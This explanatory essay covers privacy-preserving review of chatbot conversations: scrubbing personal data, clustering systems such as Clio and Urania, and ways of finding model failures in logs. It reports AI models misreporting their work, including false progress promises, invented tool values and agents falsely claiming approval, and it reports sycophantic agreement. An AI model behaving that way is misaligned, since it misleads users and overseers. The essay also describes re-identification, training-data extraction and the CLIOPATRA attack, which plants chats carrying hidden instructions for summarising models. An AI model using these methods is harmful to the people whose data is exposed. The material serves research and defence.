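In a hypothetical log of a million conversations, 50,000 contain one identifier each. A detector that finds 98% of identifiers would leave personal data in 1,000 conversations. If each of the 50,000 contained five identifiers, and the detector had an independent 98% chance of catching each one, it would catch all five in only 90.4% of those conversations (0.98 to the fifth power) and leave about 4,800 with at least one identifier. In practice misses tend to cluster, since a detector that misses an unusual surname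 once will probably miss it every time it appears.

False alarms are a separate problem. At the 46% precision that Uppala measured on customer-support text, a detector that correctly removed 49,000 identifiers would also remove about 57,000 harmless passages.

### Replacing what the detector finds

Masking usually replaces personal data with a placeholder that gives its type, such as "name 1" or "phone number". Numbered placeholders let a reviewer follow who did what. But masking can destroy the evidence of a failure. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many jailbreaks that tried to get phone numbers or home addresses out of the model. Once software has masked the reply, a reviewer can't tell whether the model gave a real person's address or made one up.

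Another option is to replace each real value with an invented one of the same type. In an example from *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, John Smith of 123 Main Street becomes Alex Doe of 456 Elm Avenue. The text still reads naturally, and if the detector misses a real name, an outsider can't easily pick it out among the invented ones. This doesn't raise the detector's recall, however. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) notes that the same limit on recall applies to every replacement method that uses the same detector.

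Invented values can also change the meaning of a conversation. An invented date of birth may turn a child into an adult, and a new city may put the user in a country with different drug laws. Software therefore has to identify which details matter to the request. *PII-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) reports that language models are still poor at this, even though they detect personal data adequately.

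A model can instead paraphrase the whole message, which also removes distinctive phrasing. This is often the most damaging choice for safety work, because a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording, and a user's slang or misspelling may be the reason the production model missed a sign of distress. Paraphrasing the production model's reply would be even worse, because reviewers need to judge the reply itself.

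### Details that identify someone without a name

In another hypothetical conversation, Tomas Reuter writes that he is 16 and keeps goal for the under-17 team in Eastmere. He gives his phone number and says he has hardly eaten since his coach dropped him before the cup final. The model praises his discipline and offers him a low-calorie meal plan.

After a detector masks his name, the town and the phone number, the text still describes a 16-year-old goalkeeper who lost his place before a cup final, and one match report in a local newspaper could identify him. An editor can change the goalkeeper to "a player in a youth team" and the cup final to "an important match", but has to keep his age and the fact that he isn't eating, because these make the reply dangerous. The team can check the edit by having a model answer both versions inside the restricted system and comparing how reviewers grade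 the answers.

Language models with web search can now do this kind of detective work cheaply. Anthropic has published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Li identified 6 of 24 participants who had mentioned specific research projects, and that another group identified 9 of 33 scientists. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches, because the participants' identities are not public.

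To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed the names and asked models to work out who was speaking. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% without web search, from what they had learned in training, so blocking searches would not have fully protected these people. Attackers can also discard weak guesses, and the high-confidence guesses from six of the set-ups were right 89–97% of the time.

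Wen and Li then applied several defences to 143 interviews and gave them to 12 set-ups. At least one set-up had already solved each of these interviews, so the percentages are useful for comparing defences but don't measure the risk to an average person.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond removing names | — | 75.1% |
| Mask other named entities with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
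| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a model trained on past attacks considers risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking did little to hide speakers' identities because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span. After masking, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked best on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the speaker. Wen and Li warn that false details may lead an attacker to an innocent person.

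These people had published a lot about themselves, and a single question to a chatbot usually reveals much less than an interview. The 3.4% from the real interviews is probably closer to the risk for ordinary users, although someone's linked chats over several months could reveal as much as an interview.

### What a model remembers from reused chats

Personal data can also leak through a model trained on the conversations. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) trained models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal data. An attacker who knew a person's name then tried to recover that person's email address, city or date of birth.

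The attacker starts with an unfinished sentence such as "The date of birth of [name] is" and collects many possible endings. Some dates are likely in any sentence, so the attacker also measures how probable each ending is after a general phrase that names nobody. The attacker ranks an ending higher if the name makes it much more probable, since the model may have learned it from that person's conversation. This method recovered more data than earlier ones, and knowing even a little about the person's situation made success considerably more likely. The attacker needs the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which many chat products don't show.

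The best-informed attacker in the experiment had the person's whole conversation with only the personal data removed. A company would give the public the same information if it trained a model on the original conversations and published a cleaned copy. Cleaning the data before training prevents the model from learning the identifiers the detector finds, but the model could still learn someone's details from the 1,000 conversations the detector misses in the hypothetical log.

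Differential privacy limits this risk without having to find the identifiers. It is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change the result of a computation only slightly. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's conversations, and for any set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, an outcome that has a 1% chance when the training data excludes Tomas's conversations can have at most about a 2.7% chance, plus δ, when it includes them. Developers usually provide this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the model during training and adding random noise.

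Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend differential privacy for chatbots, but it is poorly suited to safety training. Developers add Tomas's conversation so that the model will learn from it, and differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one person. The model can still learn from a common failure despite the added noise, because many people's conversations teach it the same thing, but it may not learn from a failure that only three users encountered. Differential privacy in training also doesn't hide the text from the staff who review it, so they still need masked or edited conversations.

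### Auditing a scrubber

To measure recall, auditors can plant invented identifiers in copies of real conversations, run the scrubber and count how many remain. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) uses a similar method on customer-service conversations in which annotators had already marked the sensitive values. If 20 of 1,000 planted identifiers remain, the estimated miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. If 50,000 conversations each contained one identifier, roughly 600 to 1,500 identifiers would remain after scrubbing.

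The planted identifiers must look like what users write. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase announcing the number came before it, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% when the number stood alone. Auditors who planted only numbers that follow such a phrase would greatly overestimate recall. They should also spell out digits, break addresses across lines, and plant names from many languages.

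People should then read a random sample of the scrubbed conversations, because planted identifiers test only the types of data that the auditors thought of. Even a large sample can miss identifiers that remain. If 1,000 of a million conversations still contain one, a reviewer who reads 3,000 at random has about a 5% chance of finding none. Reviewers will find more if they also read conversations that a second detector still flags. In WildChat, for example, Azure's detector flagged conversations that Presidio had already scrubbed. But reviewers should use only the random sample to estimate how many identifiers remain.

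A language model can do part of this checking. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 review passages that Privacy Filter had flagged but a benchmark had not labelled, and people agreed with all 100 of the decisions they checked. For passages that the benchmark had labelled but the filter had not flagged, they agreed with only 85%, so people should make the final decision about apparent misses.

Reviewers should also check a sample of what the scrubber removed to see how often it deletes harmless text or the detail that made a conversation worth studying. For some conversations, they should try to work out who the user is. They need a search tool inside the company's systems for this, because typing a user's details into a public search engine would disclose them.

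## Summarising millions of conversations without reading them

Even after scrubbing, a company has far more conversations than its staff can read, and reading them still intrudes on users. Anthropic's system, Clio, instead uses language models to read the conversations and describe them in groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain how it works and how they tested it in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have built systems with similar aims.

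### How Clio works

Clio samples conversations and extracts facets from each one. A facet is a single attribute, such as the language, the number of turns or the user's task. Ordinary software counts the turns. For open-ended facets such as the task, a small language model writes a short summary that leaves out private details. In one example from WildChat, a user asks in broken English how to stop a training run from using so much of a GPU. The model summarises this as a request for guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model.

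An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of several hundred numbers. It has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so when each list is treated as a point in space, conversations about similar things lie close together. A request to save memory during training would lie near the example even if the two shared few words.

Next, Clio groups the points with a method called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can run into the thousands. The software places k centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance

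Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the point for conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its group. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly in all of them.

A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio then groups the clusters into broader ones, and groups those again. The graphics-processor question is in a cluster about developing large language models, which is part of a broader one about machine learning. The top-level cluster is "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which is too vague to be much use to an analyst.

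In research runs, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model checks the remaining clusters' descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Analysts can then browse the clusters as a map or a tree and colour them by another facet, such as the share of refusals.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. About $45 of this paid for the small model that reads every conversation.

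### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the Anthropic team generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio clustered them without being given the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful topics, which is more relevant to safety work, it got 84% right. The team attributes the lower score partly to the test data, because Claude wrote the harmful conversations evasively and some of the topics overlapped.

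Both figures overstate how well Clio discovers topics, because it had the list of correct topics for the final step. When it created its own headings, it filed many questions about geopolitics under one that also covered technology troubleshooting.

Staff also checked real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

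For the privacy test, a model scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the team counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions were private by this measure. These results depend on the accuracy of the scoring model. It classified 98% of a test set correctly, but the team had made the private examples in that set by inserting invented personal details into harmless descriptions. The 98% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model can detect ordinary details that identify someone only in combination.

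### Safety uses

Safety runs leave out the minimum cluster size and the final audit, because staff need to find the accounts involved. Clio has helped them find abuse that looks harmless in any one conversation. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and banned them. Other clusters led staff to accounts that shared an elaborate prompt for sexual role-play and to people who were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these cases.

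Anthropic also ran Clio when unexpected activity seemed likely. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, the safety team looked for harms that nobody had listed in advance by clustering conversations that used this ability. In the months before that year's US elections, a model selected conversations about American politics, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

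A third use was to check the company's existing safety classifiers. Claude gave each of 500,000 conversations a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Clusters with low scores but many flags contained likely false positives, including job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons*. Clusters with high scores but few flags contained likely false negatives. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

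The comparison assumes the concern score is correct. Claude's scores for 200 conversations correlated well with human reviewers' scores (0.84), but a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss would not show up as a disagreement.

Clusters can also supply topics for training and test data without using any user's text. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation of how it made Claude refuse less. The company looked at the topics people raised, then hired people and used models to write new examples on those topics. *Clio*, hugobowne's page of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that usage clusters also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which tasks Claude prefers. Starting from topics protects users better than editing their chats, but it loses the exact wording that led to a bad answer.

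### Counting with fixed categories

Clusters are poor units for counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that one topic may be split across several clusters because Claude worded its summaries differently. Badly written questions can also produce false findings. If analysts ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault every time. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains.

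In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations, removed personal data, and had language models choose labels from lists written in advance. No one on the research team saw the messages. Because the categories stay the same, analysts can compare their shares over time. Sampling error is small in a sample this large, so a share of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. Labelling mistakes probably matter much more. A fixed list also can't reveal a use or a failure that nobody thought to include, except as growth in a category such as "other".

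*Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Google's software removes personal data, summarises and clusters the conversations, and discards clusters with fewer than 10 users. A model then matches each cluster to official US lists of occupations, work tasks and daily activities. This makes the results comparable with national statistics, but one wrong match misclassifies a whole cluster.

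### What the private logs show

In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies. Each group received only cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations. The table compares the Stanford study with three by AI companies.

| Study | Data | Population | Some findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million conversations, 17–24 October 2024 | Claude.ai, free and Pro users | Web and mobile app development: over 10% |
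| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million conversations, up to July 2025 | ChatGPT consumers | Non-work use: 73% in 2025, up from 53% in 2024; programming: 4.2% |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.65 million interactions, 6–19 April 2026 | Gemini app, Google's AI Mode and unpaid use of the Gemini API | Work: 14% of use outside the API; English: about a third |
| Stanford, in Anthropic's pilot | About 250,000 conversations, April–May 2026 | Claude.ai, free, Pro and Max users | Delegating consequential tasks: over half |

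Programming was much more prominent on Claude than on ChatGPT, so neither company's logs are a good guide to chatbot use in general. Google's AI Mode is part of a search engine, so the low share of work in Google's data doesn't mean that people stopped using AI for work after 2025.

Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked the model to change text they already had. Users asked for tutoring or teaching in about 10% of all messages.

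Google found that AI use at work was broad but shallow. In the median occupation with any AI use, people used it for only 21% of the occupation's tasks. For non-routine cognitive work such as design, fewer than 10% of conversations tried to automate a task from start to finish. According to Axios' *Google* (2026), Anthropic had reported more automation. Part of the gap may be because Google's data leaves out the content of paid API requests, where businesses are likely to run automated work. Outside work, government services and civic duties came up almost twenty times as often as the time people spend on them would suggest.

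The Stanford group defined consequential tasks as work that affects others or is hard to undo. People most often brought Claude these tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Early results from Oxford link pushback from users to Claude's refusals and disagreement. This finding needs more caution because Tamkin and colleagues validated Clio's descriptions of topics but not its judgments of users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

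Outside researchers also had trouble checking their questions because they couldn't read Claude conversations. They tried the questions on WildChat first, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

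### Attacks on the privacy claim

Clio's privacy depends on several imperfect safeguards not failing together. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacks these safeguards in a locally built copy of Clio, using real WildChat conversations mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their diagnosis.

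The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries. If the planted chats land in the same cluster as the real one, they make the cluster large enough to keep, and its published description may reveal the diagnosis.

The attack did better than guessing from the known facts with every model family the researchers tried. It succeeded much less often when Clio processed more conversations, but an attacker who saw a successful result could be almost certain that the diagnosis was right. The auditing model missed the leaks, often giving these descriptions its best privacy score because they contained no names. The original test set largely lacked cases that would test for this weakness.

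Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack on the real system. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, and planted chats would have to be selected by random sampling and then get past automated and human review. Sampling protects any one person well. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a one-in-400 chance of being included. An attacker who targeted several hundred people and needed to reach only one of them would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested attacks on many people at once.

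Anthropic also commissioned a group at Imperial College London to audit the pilot's results. The auditors identified no users in two weeks, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance and plant chats in it. The audit is good evidence that the published clusters are safe, but it could not test an attack that must begin before Anthropic collects the data.

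OpenAI's fixed labels are less vulnerable to this kind of attack because no model writes a free-text description that could contain a diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that planted chats could still push a small group over OpenAI's minimum of 100 users and expose its rare labels.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, relies on differential privacy rather than on trust in language models. It adds random noise wherever a conversation could influence the output. It groups the conversations into clusters and releases only noisy cluster centres. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that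 writes the final description receives only the top keywords, so a hidden instruction in a conversation cannot make it reveal the conversation's text.

The privacy parameter for these steps is the sum of their separate parameters:

ε = ε(clustering) + ε(keywords) + ε(sizes)

A smaller ε requires more noise. If the keyword step has an ε of 1, the noise changes each count by about 5 on average. A keyword from 200 conversations stays near the top, but the noise hides one that comes from only a single person's chat.

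Urania's privacy protections also remove many genuine topics. In a test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues used the topics found by a simplified version of Clio as their reference. Urania covered 91% of them without noise, 72% with the weakest privacy setting and 8% with the strictest. A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, but when it scored them separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Even the strictest setting has a total ε of 5 once the private keyword list is included, which in principle allows one conversation to make an outcome about 148 times as likely.

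A later study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), offered much stronger protection. It applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. Nearly 80% of conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people, while memes and humour were rare. The researchers had selected these clusters because they matched known social media trends, so the figures don't describe recreational use in general. The noise also prevented precise comparisons of how people worded prompts for different purposes.

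In both studies, the privacy guarantee covers single conversations rather than users. For someone with ten conversations about the same illness, the effective ε is ten times as large. An ε of 0.04 per conversation becomes 0.4, which is still small, but an ε of 5 becomes 50, which guarantees almost nothing. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues was less reliable against Urania than against Clio, even at privacy settings much weaker than companies normally use. Noise sometimes made the description name a disease that nobody in the cluster had, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At the weakest setting, the attack remained reliable with some models.

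*SHIP* (2026), which compares five private methods, points out that earlier work is also limited because it mostly releases noisy counts for one attribute at a time. Separate counts of topics and languages cannot show which topics people discuss in which language.

### How a single severe case disappears

Suppose Clio processes the conversation of Tomas, the invented 16-year-old who had hardly eaten and received a low-calorie meal plan. The summary might say only that an athlete wants a meal plan, and the conversation might join 999 others about sports nutrition. If the model that names the cluster reads 50 summaries, it has a 5% chance of seeing his, and its task is to describe what the summaries have in common. A concern score doesn't help once analysts average it across the cluster, because one score of 5 and 999 scores of 1 average 1.004.

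A research run would discard a conversation unusual enough to form its own cluster, because the cluster would be too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clio can also miss a dangerous request in a long conversation about something else, because it puts each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

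A fixed category for signs of an eating disorder could include Tomas's conversation, but the published result would be a percentage, and differential privacy is designed to hide individuals like him. To find his case, a company must have a model judge each conversation separately and pass the worst ones to someone with permission to read them.

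## Finding failures that no test was written for

A model that judges conversations one at a time against a list of known failures will find only those failures. Sheahan describes a search at OpenAI that instead looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then works back to what the model did.

### Starting from the user's mood

LLM judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data. They first look for a decline in the user's mood, which may show as an open complaint or a gradual change of tone. They then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could have caused the decline. If so, they explain the fault, quote the evidence, describe the apparent effect on the user, and rate the severity on a scale from 0 (no fault) to 7. Models then cluster the diagnoses, so that many separate complaints about one habit appear as a single pattern.

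Nobody tells the judges which faults to expect. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, asked it to go faster, and then asked where the work was. ChatGPT admitted it could not do the task. The judge inferred from the contradictions between these messages that the earlier progress reports were false.

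The user's reaction mattered even more with the spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so a judge given only the request and the code might have accepted the code. In the next message, the user said, surprised and annoyed, that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without this message.

Other finds are partly luck. One judge detected distress in messages that a user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite. The messages were pleas to another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The distress was unrelated to ChatGPT's answers, but detecting it turned up a conversation worth reviewing.

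Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Searching these conversations helps, but most violations may be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in 50,000 of a million conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 50,000 contain 1,000 violations and the other 950,000 contain 9,500. A team that searched only the first group would have to examine 50 conversations for each violation and would miss about 90% of all violations.

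The search therefore depends heavily on the judge. OpenAI tested three models as judges on a mixture of production conversations and red-team prompts. GPT-5 had the best combined score for precision and recall, followed by o3 and o1, mainly because the newer models missed fewer faults. GPT-5's severity scores were also closest to those of human experts. All three models are more than a year old, so current judges may do better. But their precision will be lower on ordinary traffic, which has a smaller share of bad cases than this test set.

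### Why mood is a poor training target

OpenAI uses users' moods only to choose which conversations to examine, so a user's anger at a correct refusal leads to one unnecessary review. Rewarding good moods in training would teach the model not to refuse in such cases.

Training on mood would also reward failures that users enjoy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate persecution stories. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some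 users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and a score based on their mood at the time would have missed that regret.

Rewarding a model for users' mood would also make failures harder to find. In the background-work example, each new delivery time the model promised may have kept the user calm a little longer, so the reward could teach it to make more such promises. Fewer conversations would then show a decline in mood, and the team might mistake this for a drop in failures.

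### Corrections, repeated requests and silence

A user's correction gives more specific information than signs of a bad mood. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from public chats in which users repeated a request, pointed out an error or asked for clarification. They had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

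The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the problem. A judge that saw the original request and both revisions, but not the feedback, preferred that revision in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. A judge should therefore read the user's next message as well as the reply. The exact figures are uncertain because another model decided which revisions had resolved the problem, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check.

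Many corrections also reveal a preference rather than an error. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not wrong. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Some users never explain the problem. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described repeating their input or abandoning the chat when it went wrong. Software can easily find near-identical messages in a row. An abandoned chat is harder to interpret, since satisfied users leave too.

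In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much dissatisfaction is visible in text. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked disappointing replies. Such a reply came directly before 17.8% of the users' messages, so random guessing would give an average precision of 17.8%. The best detector reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26%. Some detectors did much better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. For example, the word "SHORTER" is easier to recognise as a complaint after a request for an Instagram profile. But ordinary changes of topic caused false alarms.

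### Claims that contradict the tool records

When a model uses tools, a reviewer can check its claims against the log without relying on the user's reaction. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts an answer as fabricated if it reports an action or result that would have required a tool but the log contains no tool output. Refusals and statements of what the model intends to do don't count.

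This rule would miss the lamp shop's false courier claim, because that log does contain output from the order look-up. The shop would have to match each claim to the particular call it requires, and should also check what the tool returned. In a laboratory test, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, under a typical deployment prompt, the main model never invented a value when a tool reported a time-out or server error. When the tool reported success but hid the value because of missing permissions, the model invented one in 45.3% of cases.

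The saved record can be incomplete as well. *Hearsay* (2026) compared the tool calls a model had sent with those saved by SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing, mostly because SWE-agent had rejected them without recording them. A reviewer with only the saved file could wrongly conclude that the model never made those calls.

Outside researchers have found false claims of this kind in public logs. WildChat's chatbot had no tools, so any claim to have used one was false. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues had models screen 11,429 WildChat conversations containing Python code, then checked 754 candidates by hand. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked, such as opening a link or running code. The chatbot explicitly said it lacked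 an ability in only about 31% of these. In others, it claimed to have tested code or to have set a reminder for a phone call in two days. One user objected when the chatbot got the subject of a linked article wrong, but users didn't comment on many of the false claims.

Coding agents with real tools also misreport their work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents, for instance, falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their changes.

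### Comparing versions and sorting open-ended labels

Running the same search on two model versions can show what an update changed. In OpenAI's search, faults more often concerned tone in GPT-5 conversations than in GPT-4o conversations, and untrue statements were less common. GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest. These findings matched public comments and OpenAI's internal tests, which suggests that the judges detect real differences. But people may use a new version for different tasks, which could change the mix of faults.

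Giving each version the same prompts removes this problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had newer models answer 2,000 prompts from WildChat. The share of conversations that a judge labelled as failures fell from 41.7% with the original answers to under 10%. However, the judges also labelled Claude Sonnet 4.6 as giving users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. A team that tracked only the overall failure rate would have missed this increase. Developers can make similar comparisons before release by replaying logged conversations.

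A search can also ignore user reactions. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) used a small model to read WildChat conversations and describe any failure with a label of three to eight words and a one-sentence description. The model looked for faults such as silently ignored instructions, which keyword searches cannot find because no specific word marks them. A team can cluster such labels to find faults that recur in unrelated conversations. Clio groups conversations by topic, so it would scatter these cases among clusters such as cookery, law and programming.

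### What the judges get wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 public coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to an agent's work. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes and quoted the evidence for each. A second pass by the same model rejected almost half of them, some because the first pass had flagged behaviour that the developer accepted, and others because it had attributed a failure to the agent when files or tool calls were missing from the log. Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%.

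Failures were easier to detect in these logs than to explain. Agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of the confirmed episodes, and in nearly half of these the judge could not determine the cause. The judge's severity labels matched the experts' final labels only 64% of the time. The experts had initially agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a team should treat small differences in severity as noise.

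Angry users can be wrong too. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, instructs its judge to compare the content of the user's message with the agent's latest action rather than rely on tone alone. Objections are also common in ordinary work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that developers objected to or interrupted Claude Code on about half of their turns.

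A few conversations can also supply a large share of the objections. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five replies that a user could check. In at least a tenth of these conversations, users questioned or disputed 70% or more of those replies. Teams should therefore count affected conversations or accounts instead of messages, because otherwise one persistent user could make a rare fault look common.

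### Failures that leave no complaint

The biggest gap in a search based on user reactions is failures that users don't react to. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations and counted 62,557 with some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. The failures were clearly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. Common invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a slightly different question.

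Part of this result comes from short conversations, since a user who sends only one message has no chance to object. In conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share drops to 50%, which would still mean that a search for complaints misses half the failures. The labels also call for some caution, because Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of cases when both read the same short report of warning signs, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Some of the higher agreement probably comes from reading the same report.

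Some harm appears only after the chat has ended. For example, a developer can be happy with code that contains a security vulnerability. Baumann and colleagues linked coding sessions to the changes developers later saved. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where agents wrote more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed, so the agents may not explain the whole gap.

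To find such failures, a team needs information about the outcome. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users donated conversations with ratings and notes on how things turned out. Of 194 conversations, 45 contained failures, and most of those failures could be understood only with the user's note. A company could link its logs to later refunds, reopened support tickets or reversed code changes, if its privacy rules allow it.

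### From a diagnosis to an owner

A team should first confirm the diagnosis. A reviewer reads the quoted passages in context, without seeing the severity score, and compares the reply with the written policy. For the background-work case, the reviewer must also check whether that version of ChatGPT had any feature for working between messages. If it did, the promise may have been reasonable and the feature may have failed. If the reviewer can't tell from the log, they should mark the case as unclear and note which records are missing.

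Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure. They restore the system prompt and tools, give the model the conversation up to the bad reply, and collect many new replies. If the model fails 10% of the time, three attempts have only a 27% chance of showing the failure, while 20 attempts have an 88% chance. The engineer can then change one detail at a time, such as the size of the task or the user's deadline, to see what triggers the false promise. A case that the current model no longer fails can still be used to test later models.

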